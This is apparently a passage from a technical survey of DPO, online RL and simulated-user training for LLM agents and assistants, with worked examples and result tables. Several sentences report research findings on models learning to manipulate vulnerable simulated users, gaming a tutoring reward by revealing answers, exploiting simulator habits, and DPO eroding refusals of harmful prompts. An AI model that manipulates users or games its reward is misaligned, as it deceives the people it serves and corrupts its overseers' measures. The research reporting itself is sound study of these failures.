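Suppose a model gives the better response in a pair a log-probability of −20 and the worse one −22. After training, the figures are −25 and −40. DPO measures each response against its own starting point, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[(-25+20)-(-40+22)]\big) = -\log\sigma(1.3)\approx 0.24$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.24 even though the better response is now about 150 times less probable than before ($e^5\approx 148$). Because probabilities add up to 1, the lost probability has moved to responses outside the pair.

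Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" also made "Yes" less likely, but the probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

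Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by how well that token's vector matches the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels what the two words share, and the remainder may point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

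In a made-up example, each vector has two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how casual it is. The training direction is (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), and each token's score changes by the dot product of its vector with that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
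| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

"No" was 3.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 26 times as likely, so the loss has gone down, but the model mostly answers "Yes". (The example ignores changes to the token vectors themselves, which would help "No" a little.)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the preferred responses lost more probability when the scores were higher. The amount of text that differed between the two responses did not predict this loss. In the most similar pairs, the dispreferred response was often the longer one. That could be a problem for games, where a failed episode often runs to the turn limit and a win ends early, although these experiments covered only single responses.

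Displacement is often harmless, and DPO has improved many chat models despite it. The risk depends on which responses gain the displaced probability, and the DPO loss does not control this.

### Responses that the pairs do not cover

The theory behind DPO assumes that the training data cover every response the model might give. A real dataset usually has only two responses for each context, and the loss contains no term for a third. If probability shifts to a bad third response, the training data contain nothing to correct the shift.

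Online RL corrects this kind of error during training. If "Yes" becomes likely, the model says it, the scorer gives it a low reward, and the next update makes it less likely. With fixed pairs, developers may not notice the error until they test the model. Li's whole-dialogue DPO run in the Playschool Challenge may be an example. In a live game, the model's new chatty introductions would have failed at once, and the model could have learned from those failures through RL. An unseen game is an extreme case of missing coverage, since none of the pairs comes from it.

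*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) is an early controlled comparison of training on fixed and fresh preference pairs. Both kinds of training used the same loss, from a close relative of DPO called IPO. The offline runs used a fixed set of pairs. In the online runs, the current model wrote new pairs, and a preference model trained on the original set judged which response was better, so neither method had more original preference data. In the final test, a larger preference model judged the responses in place of humans.

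Tang and colleagues compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, on one summarisation dataset and three chat datasets. Online training generally performed better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The offline runs had an advantage, because the researchers tried many settings for them and only one for the online runs.

Coverage is only part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues trained an offline model on every pair from an online run, in shuffled order, but on most of the datasets it hardly improved. The order matters because a pair seems to be most useful while the model still gives responses like those in it. Light shuffling did no harm. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model than when both came from much better-trained models.

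These results are a little old and may not carry over to current models. Most of the policies had only 770 million parameters. With larger policies, up to 11 billion, shuffled online data came closer to true online training on two of the three tasks tested. Shuffled data also matched online training when the loss only imitated the better response in each pair, so some of the problem comes from contrasting the two responses. None of the tasks involved a series of actions in an environment.

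The online models wrote better responses than the offline models, even though they did no better than chance at telling which response in the original pairs was better. The offline models got this right 60 to 70% of the time. Monitoring DPO by its loss can therefore be misleading, because a model can learn to rank recorded behaviour without learning to behave well.

### Fresh pairs can fail too

DPO can make a model less safe even when the preference pairs are drawn from the model being trained, an approach that Tang and colleagues' results might support. Razin and colleagues later sampled two responses from each model to prompts it ought to refuse, labelled refusals as better, and trained with DPO. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on new prompts.

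The models already refused most of the prompts, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved to harmful answers. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards probability on the preferred response, prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar representations in the model worked better and raised the refusal rate. New preference pairs therefore need two clearly different responses.

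### Which turn was at fault?

Episodes with many turns add another problem. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used a version of DPO that adds up the model's turns in each episode:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_k\mid c^w_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_k\mid c^w_k)} - \beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_k\mid c^l_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_k\mid c^l_k)}\right)\right]$$

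Here $a_k$ is the model's response at turn $k$, $c_k$ is everything before it, and $w$ and $l$ mark the winning and losing episodes. Since the loss uses only these sums, it pushes every turn in the winning episode up equally and every turn in the losing episode down equally.

Suppose the hidden word in two games of Wordle is "plant". The winner guesses "crane", "giant" and "plant". The loser guesses "crane", "crank" and "slant", and then has no guesses left. Both games open with "crane" in the same context, so that guess cancels out of the DPO loss. The loss penalizes "slant", which fits the clues from "crane", as heavily as "crank", which reuses two letters that the player knows are absent.

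With enough pairs, good moves should appear in both winning and losing episodes and roughly cancel, while bad moves appear mostly in the losing ones. Online RL with one reward at the end has the same difficulty assigning credit, as *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) explains, but it keeps producing new episodes to average over. Some RL methods also assign credit more finely. *DPEPO* (2026) describes one, GiGPO, which groups steps by shared states to calculate an advantage for each step.

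The two episodes in a preference pair may not be comparable. In Tajwar and colleagues' version of Minesweeper, the program places the mines after the player's first move, so the winning and losing games can have different boards. They acknowledge that DPO is not strictly valid in this case, though they saw no significant effect on performance.

### Learning from an agent's own failures

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to pairs of whole episodes in WebShop, SciWorld and ALFWorld. Its method, ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation), starts with SFT on expert episodes. The model then attempts each training task once. ETO pairs each attempt with the expert's episode for the same task, unless both earned the same reward, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO. The model can then make new attempts for another round.

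The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "SFT plus own successes" is rejection sampling fine-tuning with the expert episodes kept in the training data.

| Method | WebShop | SciWorld, seen | SciWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT plus own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
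| SFT, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then DPO (ETO) | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The unseen SciWorld tasks provide the best evidence of transfer. They are variations on the training tasks, such as boiling lead instead of water. DPO raised the score by 12.0 points on unseen tasks, compared with 6.4 on seen tasks. Two other base models gained 10.3 and 11.0 points on the unseen tasks, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Adding the model's own successes to SFT raised the score by only 1.3 points, which suggests that the model learned something from failures that it did not learn from more successes.

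The ALFWorld result is weaker evidence of transfer. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes ALFWorld's unseen set as 134 household tasks in new rooms, with different layouts and object positions. DPO's lead over SFT amounts to seven tasks, and the SFT model scored higher in the new rooms than in familiar ones, so the new rooms don't seem to have been harder. Song and colleagues didn't test models outside the environment they were trained in, and they leave that to future work.

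PPO did badly in SciWorld and worse in ALFWorld. Song and colleagues blame unstable training, especially in ALFWorld, where the only reward is for complete success. These results count against their PPO setup but don't rule out online RL for these tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RLVMR*, later trained agents in both environments with online RL that rewards useful steps as well as success. The agent labels its steps as planning, exploration or reflection, and a program uses fixed rules to reward those that help solve the task.

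Zhang and colleagues report that their 7B model succeeded on 83.6% of tasks in the hardest unseen split, with fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. They argue that rewarding only final success can reinforce flawed or wasteful ways of reaching it, leaving agents brittle. Song and colleagues' SciWorld scores include partial credit, so we can't use these figures to rank RL against DPO, but they make it hard to treat the earlier PPO result as typical.

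### Finer pairs are not always better

In WebShop, Song and colleagues found that comparing single steps worked worse than comparing whole episodes, even though it should make it easier to tell which action caused a failure. They followed an expert episode up to some step, let the model choose the next action, and used the final reward to judge that action. With the same training settings as before, the score fell to 8.3, compared with 67.4 for whole episodes and 63.1 for SFT alone. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, still no better than SFT. Mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3.

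The likely reason is that the labels were wrong too often. A model can choose a sensible action and still fail ten steps later, and the final reward marks the sensible action as bad. Pairs of whole episodes at least have correct labels, because one episode earned more reward than the other. *Davinci-Tool*'s branching method should reduce this problem, but it takes more compute.

Two rounds of this process improved the results in WebShop and SciWorld, but performance declined from the third. In ALFWorld, the model was worse than SFT after the second round. Song and colleagues think the model overfitted to the tasks and expert episodes, which stayed the same in every round even though the model's attempts were new.

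DPO also needed a reasonable starting point. Without any expert episodes, the original Llama model scored 17.9 in WebShop, and DPO on pairs of its own attempts lowered that to 12.5. SFT on its own successful attempts raised the score to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2.

### Ten kinds of task, with one left out

Tajwar and colleagues tested transfer to new games more directly. They built ten groups of tasks in which the model has to gather information over several turns: Twenty Questions, Guess My City, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery, customer service, a puzzle about patterns of binary digits, and a bandit task. In the bandit task, the model presses buttons that give rewards with different hidden probabilities, and after 20 presses it has to name the button most likely to give a reward.

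Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated all the training episodes, usually 20 per task, with enough randomness to vary them. SFT used 17,181 successful episodes. DPO, with an added SFT term to limit displacement, then used 5,260 pairs. The preferred episode in each pair succeeded in the fewest turns, and the other was a random choice from those that failed or took much longer. Tajwar and colleagues used only one pair per task because several pairs for the same task made displacement worse. This method, called PAPRIKA, raised the average success rate across all ten task groups by 47% of its original value.

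To test transfer, they trained on nine task groups and tested on the tenth. Success on the bandit task rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, without any bandit episodes in training. They tested 100 sets of payout probabilities four times each, so the gain is 80 extra successes in 400 attempts, far more than chance would explain. The model also improved on the other left-out groups they report, but hardly at all on Mastermind.

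Part of the bandit gain may come from learning to format answers. Wordle, Mastermind and several other groups require the model to put its answer between the same markers as in the bandit task, and one badly formatted turn fails the whole episode. A bandit episode has 21 turns, so a model that formats 97% of its turns correctly would complete only 53% of episodes without a formatting error, while one that formats 99% correctly would complete 81%. A small improvement in formatting could therefore produce a large gain, and the success rate alone doesn't show whether the gain came from better formatting or better button choices.

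The Mastermind results are also surprising, because Mastermind resembles Wordle much more than the bandit task resembles any other task in the set. Similarity between games evidently doesn't predict transfer very well. Mastermind may have been too hard for this model, which solved only 39% of the training codes even with 100 attempts at each. The bandit result is also limited, because in a standard version of the task that measures losses along the way, PAPRIKA helped when there were few buttons, but its advantage disappeared as the number grew.

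The general abilities of Tajwar and colleagues' model barely changed. Its IFEval score rose from 84.4 to 85.4, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46.7 to 46.2. Li's Playschool model, which learned from other models' games, lost over 16 points on IFEval. Tajwar and colleagues trained their model on its own outputs and used low learning rates, either of which could explain why it forgot so little.

As a check, they trained another copy of the model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4. It got worse on all the task groups, so training on multi-turn conversations isn't enough by itself. They suspect that ordinary conversations teach coherence but not how to gather information. But the text also came from a different model, which may have caused some of the decline.

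This experiment doesn't show how much of the transfer came from DPO. On four task groups, the model did better after SFT and DPO than after SFT alone, but Tajwar and colleagues don't describe those groups as held out from training. They also didn't run online RL. They chose DPO because it needs less compute, and they expect online RL would do better.

### What the successful pairs have in common

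Neither the source of the pairs nor their length explains on its own when DPO works. The scores below use different measures, so only the direction of change within a row is meaningful. The "before" scores are from the model just before DPO.

| Experiment | Better side | Worse side | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, whole episodes | Expert | Own failed or weaker attempt | 63.1 | 67.4 |
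| Song, single steps | Action judged good by final reward | Action judged bad by final reward | 63.1 | 8.3 |
| Li, whole dialogues | Recorded win | Recorded failure | 43.85 | 12.35 |
| Li, single Wordle turns | Good reply | The same reply with one planted error | 43.85 | 46.83 |
| Razin, refusals | Own response, usually a refusal | Own response, usually another refusal | 74.4 | 33.4 |

In the two experiments that raised scores, the difference between the preferred and rejected examples was close to what the model needed to learn. Song and colleagues paired an expert's episode with the model's own weaker attempt at the same task, and Li used planted errors that a program could verify. In the failures, the model probably learned something else from the difference. Labels based on final rewards were wrong for some individual actions, recorded games from many models differed in writing style,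 and paired refusals differed in ways that had little to do with safety.

Fresh pairs help because they show the model's current mistakes. That may be why whole episodes worked for Song and colleagues but not for Li, whose failed dialogues showed other models' mistakes. Tajwar and colleagues also took their pairs entirely from the model, choosing episodes with very different outcomes to keep the contrast clear.

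Variety is the most plausible explanation for PAPRIKA's success in transferring to new kinds of task, because a model trained on nine different games can't rely on one game's routine. But Tajwar and colleagues didn't vary the number of task groups, and they only hypothesize that more groups would help further. *Code2Logic* provides evidence for variety, but from GRPO on single questions. The same test for DPO over many turns would need only subsets of the pairs that Tajwar and colleagues have already published.

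## Assistants trained with simulated users

Dialogue games have rules and a program that can score them, but a request for help with a blog post has neither. Training also needs thousands of conversations, and people are too slow and expensive to take part in them all. Researchers therefore have a second language model play the user. Assistants trained this way usually do better with the simulated user, whatever the training method. Whether they also do better with people is less certain, and no test with people compares DPO with another training method.

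### Scoring a reply by the turns that follow

If a judge rates each reply on its own, a clarifying question looks unhelpful, because its benefit comes only after the user has answered. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by simulating the conversation that would follow it. For a reply $m$ to a history $h$, from a user with goal $g$, the score is

$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

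Here $f$ is a possible continuation and $R^*$ is a score for the whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given the goal. The program continues the conversation three times from each reply, for up to two more turns, and averages the scores. $R^*$ is a measure of task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also deletes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero when checked for a correct solution, since the first was wrong and the second contained no solution. The question scored higher when the next turns were simulated, because the user's answer led to correct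 code.

This score depends on how the simulated user behaves. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that answering directly succeeds 30% of the time, while asking first succeeds 60% of the time if the user gives a useful answer and 10% otherwise. If the simulated user gives useful answers 90% of the time, asking first succeeds 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1). If real users give useful answers only 30% of the time, asking first succeeds 25% of the time, and the assistant should have answered directly. Wu and colleagues prompted the simulated user to start with vague requests and to provide details when the assistant asks for them, so the prompt favours questions by design.

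### Four versions of one assistant

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: writing a document, writing code and solving maths problems. For the offline versions, GPT-4o generated the assistant's replies in 500 conversations per task. The SFT version learned to imitate the replies with the highest simulated scores, and the DPO version learned from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies.

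One online version was the SFT model trained further with PPO, the predecessor of GRPO that uses a second network to predict rewards. The other was the offline DPO model trained further with online DPO, which uses preferences from new simulations involving the current model.

The document score is BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of a target article. The code and maths scores are the percentages of problems solved. The interactivity score is a language model's rating out of 100, averaged here over the three tasks.

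| Version | Documents | Code | Maths | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 37 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 47 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 56 |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 57 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 60 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 68 |

PPO did best on documents and code, and online DPO did best on maths and interactivity, but many of the gaps are small. Of the 200 maths problems, online DPO solved 33, offline DPO 31, SFT 27 and PPO 26. The online versions also had more training than the offline ones, so it's unclear how much of any gain came from fresh conversations and how much from the extra training.

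The 18.5% improvement in task performance that the paper reports is a relative gain over the untrained model when prompted to ask questions. In absolute terms, online DPO gained 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, but the training reward included a similar rating. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both training and testing, so all these results are in-domain.

### Asking questions in a new setting

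Wu and colleagues tested transfer by giving the online DPO model trained on coding conversations a set of questions about text passages, called Abg-CoQA. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the model should ask for clarification on those and answer the rest directly.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 9.6% |
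| After online DPO on coding | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

The trained model asked more often in both cases, so some of what transferred was a general habit of asking. It also got better at telling the two cases apart. Its d′, which measures this ability separately from any overall tendency to ask, rose from 0.32 to 0.66, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.69. This skill did transfer to a different task, but Wu and colleagues tested only the online DPO version, so SFT might have transferred just as well.

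They also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the untrained one, or the untrained one with the prompt to ask questions. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained one. Some complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. The study is good evidence that the whole procedure can help people, but it doesn't compare the training methods.

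### Finding the turn that mattered

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares imitation with two forms of offline preference learning on tasks where the assistant has to discover what a collaborator wants. In the programming task, the assistant gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask about the details. Llama-3.1-70B plays the collaborator and answers from reference code that the assistant can't see. Ten hidden tests then check the function. In the design task, the assistant writes a web page, and a model that can see images describes how the page differs from a target.

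Their method, SWEET-RL, first trains a critic, a model that scores single turns. For programming, the critic is a language model that sees the reference solution $z$. Its score for a turn of $L$ tokens is

$$A_\phi(a_k)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_{k,l}\mid c_{k,l},z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{k,l}\mid c_{k,l},z)}$$

where $a_{k,l}$ is token $l$ of turn $k$ and $c_{k,l}$ is everything before it. The critic learns from pairs of recorded episodes, and training raises the total score of the better episode relative to the worse one. No label identifies the good turns. But the critic can see from the solution which questions concern a detail that the assistant needs.

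The assistant then writes 16 candidate replies at each recorded turn. The critic ranks them, and DPO trains on pairs with one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half. The candidates come from the model being trained, but this stage needs no new conversations with the simulated user.

| Method, starting from Llama-3.1-8B | Programming tasks solved | Designs closer to the target than GPT-4o's |
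|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| SFT on successful episodes | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole episodes | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

In programming, SWEET-RL beat imitation by 12.2 points and whole-episode DPO by 6.0. With 1,000 test tasks, even the smaller lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead depends on giving the critic the solution, because without it the result fell to 31.2%, below whole-episode DPO. That limits the method to training tasks with a known right answer, which many real requests don't have.

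Imitating a weaker model can also hurt a stronger one. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 70B model on the 8B model's episodes, SFT lowered its success rate from 35.0% to 31.9%, while whole-episode DPO raised it to 41.8% and SWEET-RL to 45.6%. SFT trains the stronger model to copy the weaker model's actions even when it could produce better ones, whereas DPO can still use the contrast between good and bad episodes. The test tasks were new but of the same two kinds as the training tasks. Zhou and colleagues didn't run PPO or GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show how SWEET-RL compares with online RL.

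### Changing the simulated user

In a more demanding test, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3B model with GRPO, varying only the simulated user (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*). The simplest simulator was a language model that role-played a user, with a prompt adapted from *CollabLLM*. A more realistic version started from real opening messages and took on different personalities. The last was a model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

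They also trained a copy without any simulated user. It wrote single replies to recorded WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored them.

The first three score columns are judges' ratings out of 100. The "new fine-tuned user" was trained on later WildChat conversations and was not used to train any assistant. The last column gives the percentage of checklist items that the replies satisfied on WildBench, which uses real requests.

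| Assistant trained with | Role-played user | Fine-tuned user | New fine-tuned user | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 53.6 |
| More realistic role-play | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| Recorded conversations | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 61.0 |

The assistant trained with the role-played user gained 20 points with that user but only 12 with the fine-tuned users. Suh and colleagues call this a failure to generalise, which is too strong for a gain of 12 points. But in a study of writing tasks with 283 participants, people preferred this assistant to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user in 58.1%.

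This seems to contradict the successful user study in *CollabLLM*, which used much the same role-playing prompt, but the two studies measured different things. In the later one, participants chose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A question that only helps two turns later does badly in that design. Participants in the earlier study instead rated a whole conversation with one assistant. The base models and rewards also differed, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

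Using a larger role-playing model as the simulated user didn't reliably improve the assistant, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulated user from 14B to 32B raised the assistant's WildBench score from 61.5 to 64.8. *UserRL* (2025) reports better results from training with GPT-4o as the simulated user than with Qwen3-32B, so a stronger role-playing model may still help in some settings.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* that the choice of simulated user mattered much less. They trained a 1.5B assistant with GRPO against 4B simulated users, some prompted and some fine-tuned. Its WildBench score rose from 28.8% to between 39.8% and 41.4%, whichever simulated user they used. All their conversations started from a real user's message, so the fairest comparison is with the more realistic role-play in the table above, where the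 gap was 3.8 points. WildBench tests only one reply to a recorded conversation, so it may also miss problems that build up over several turns.

### When the simulator and people disagree

*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, by Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), reports results on two outside datasets, but these are weak evidence of transfer because both datasets have their own RL training sets and a simulated user determines the main scores. The paper compares several kinds of online RL, including a version of GRPO that looks ahead through simulated turns, as *CollabLLM* does, but it doesn't include DPO.

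Its human evaluation is more informative. The new method gave a higher reward when the simulated user was less likely to end the conversation. On the main dataset, it lengthened conversations with that user from 3.91 exchanges to 5.23. With human experts, conversations lengthened only from 4.53 exchanges after SFT to 4.95. GPT-5 rated the new model as more engaging than the SFT model (3.82 against 3.70 out of 4), but the experts rated the two about the same (2.77 against 2.79).

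A simulator designed for its task may do better. *StudentSim* (2026) compares three versions of a chess tutor: one trained with SFT alone, one with GRPO and GPT-5.4 as the simulated student, and one with GRPO and a student simulator trained for the purpose. Competitive players rated the last version's guidance highest. The paper presents this as a proof of concept.

### Do online methods exploit the simulator more?

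Online RL is likely to fit a model to a simulated user's habits more closely than training on a fixed dataset does. With a fixed dataset, the model can learn those habits only as far as they appear in the recorded conversations. In online RL, if a phrase happens to satisfy the simulated user, the model earns reward for it, uses it more often and gets more chances to refine it.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two agents by online RL with the same language model playing the user, but at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's replies are. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards during training, but its performance deteriorated in tests with other models, while the agent trained with the more varied user maintained its performance.

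In tutoring, language models that act as confused students learn unnaturally well, according to *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026). The paper also describes an earlier system, TutorRL, that rewarded a tutor when a simulated student could solve the same problem after their conversation. Telling the student the answer raises that reward, so TutorRL needed a penalty for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that even when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, RL taught models to manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest.

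Offline methods can also have this problem, because the simulated user shapes their data too. In *CollabLLM*, it influenced which replies SFT copied and which DPO preferred. But none of these experiments measures whether online training makes the problem worse. *LOGIGEN*'s comparison and the one by Suh and colleagues involve only online RL, while Wu and colleagues compared online and offline versions only with the simulated user they had used in training.

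Results for the assistant trained on recorded conversations suggest that the simulated user may matter more than online training itself. This assistant also learned by GRPO from its own replies, but it couldn't influence what the user said next. It did better on WildBench than any assistant trained with a role-played user. It had an advantage there because WildBench has the same format as its training, but it also did better with both fine-tuned users. Testing all four *CollabLLM* versions with one of those users would take fairly few resources and show whether the online versions lose more of their gains than the offline ones.

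## Online reinforcement learning in one environment, tested in others

Training environments are expensive to build, so developers would like skills learned in one to transfer to others. Two studies trained models with GRPO in one text environment at a time and tested them in several others. Neither has a DPO arm or a full SFT arm, so they measure how far online RL transfers but can't establish whether it transfers better than the alternatives. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) found small average gains in unseen environments, whereas Liu and colleagues (2026) usually found losses.

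### Large gains at home, small ones elsewhere

Xi and colleagues used five environments. WebShop simulates a shop, and ALFWorld simulates a household. In SearchQA, the model answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it gathers ingredients and crafts Minecraft items, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms to find and carry objects. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one environment at a time, with eight attempts per task, and tested each trained model in all five. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100.

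| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised scores in the training environment by 15 to 79 points across the two model sizes. In the other environments, the average gain was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, and 28 of the 40 scores rose.

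The 7B model's average gain depends heavily on BabyAI, where scores rose whatever the training environment. Without BabyAI as a test, it halves to 1.7 points. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, neither model gained on average from training in other environments. Xi and colleagues think these two are hard to transfer to because they accept only exact actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action.

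Harder tasks seem to be much less of an obstacle than a new environment. Training on only the easier half of WebShop raised the 7B model's score on the harder half from 17.4 to 77.5.

### The best and worst cases

The 7B model transferred best from SearchQA to WebShop, where its score rose by 18.5 points. Both environments involve searching. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the important details and picked the right item.

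Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with WebShop training adding only 2.1 points on SearchQA. SearchQA training helped with shopping but lowered the ALFWorld score by 9.8 points.

The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Of the five environments, only BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude from reading the episodes that the model came to rely on this list and couldn't form valid actions without it.

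That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 3B model had the same BabyAI training, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model also improved a little on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't list actions either. Hiding the list during BabyAI training or adding one to WebShop would test the explanation directly, but Xi and colleagues report neither.

### Changing only the interface

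A more controlled experiment keeps the tasks the same and changes the harness, the program that writes the agent's prompt, names its tools, formats their output and sets how much history is kept. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five harness components, which gives 243 combinations. They used GRPO to train one copy of a 30B model with a single harness and another copy with 18 different ones.

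On the benchmark closest to the training tasks, the two copies scored almost the same through the original harness (59.8 and 59.6). Through 18 unseen combinations, the copy trained on one harness scored 48.1 and the copy trained on many scored 58.6. The untrained model scored 34.8 on the same combinations, so RL through a single harness did transfer, but the copy trained that way scored nearly 12 points lower than it had through the original harness.

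The unseen combinations were made of parts that the second copy had already trained on separately. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, was a harder test because Bai and colleagues had used none of its parts in the training harnesses. The advantage of varied training shrank to 3.6 points on Claude Code (49.6 against 46.0). Varied harnesses helped RL much as varied prompts helped SFT in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment.

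Bai and colleagues also compared SFT with RL, which few studies of interface transfer do. They trained models through another outside harness, OpenClaw, and tested them in Claude Code. With a 4B model, SFT averaged 35.1 over three benchmarks and RL averaged 33.4. With the 30B model, the averages were 38.1 and 36.3. SFT was ahead on every benchmark at both sizes. The result may depend as much on the quality of the recorded episodes as on the method, but it does not support the idea that RL is naturally less tied to an interface.

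### One environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The second round lowered the score in the first environment by only 2.0 points on average. For example, a model trained on WebShop scored 86.5 there, and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft. The largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after further training on SearchQA.

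In the full results, models that had earlier RL in another environment scored lower in the second environment than models trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference over all pairs was −2.3 points. The paper nevertheless describes the score in the second environment as matching or exceeding what training there alone achieves.

Training in one environment could still lower scores in others. Adding BabyAI training to a model trained on TextCraft lowered its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Adding it to a model trained on SearchQA lowered the score only from 47.1 to 44.4, so learning to search may have partly protected WebShop performance.

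The order of training also mattered. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one works as an easy-to-hard curriculum. Training in all five environments in turn worked about as well as training on a mixture of them.

### Losses in the second study

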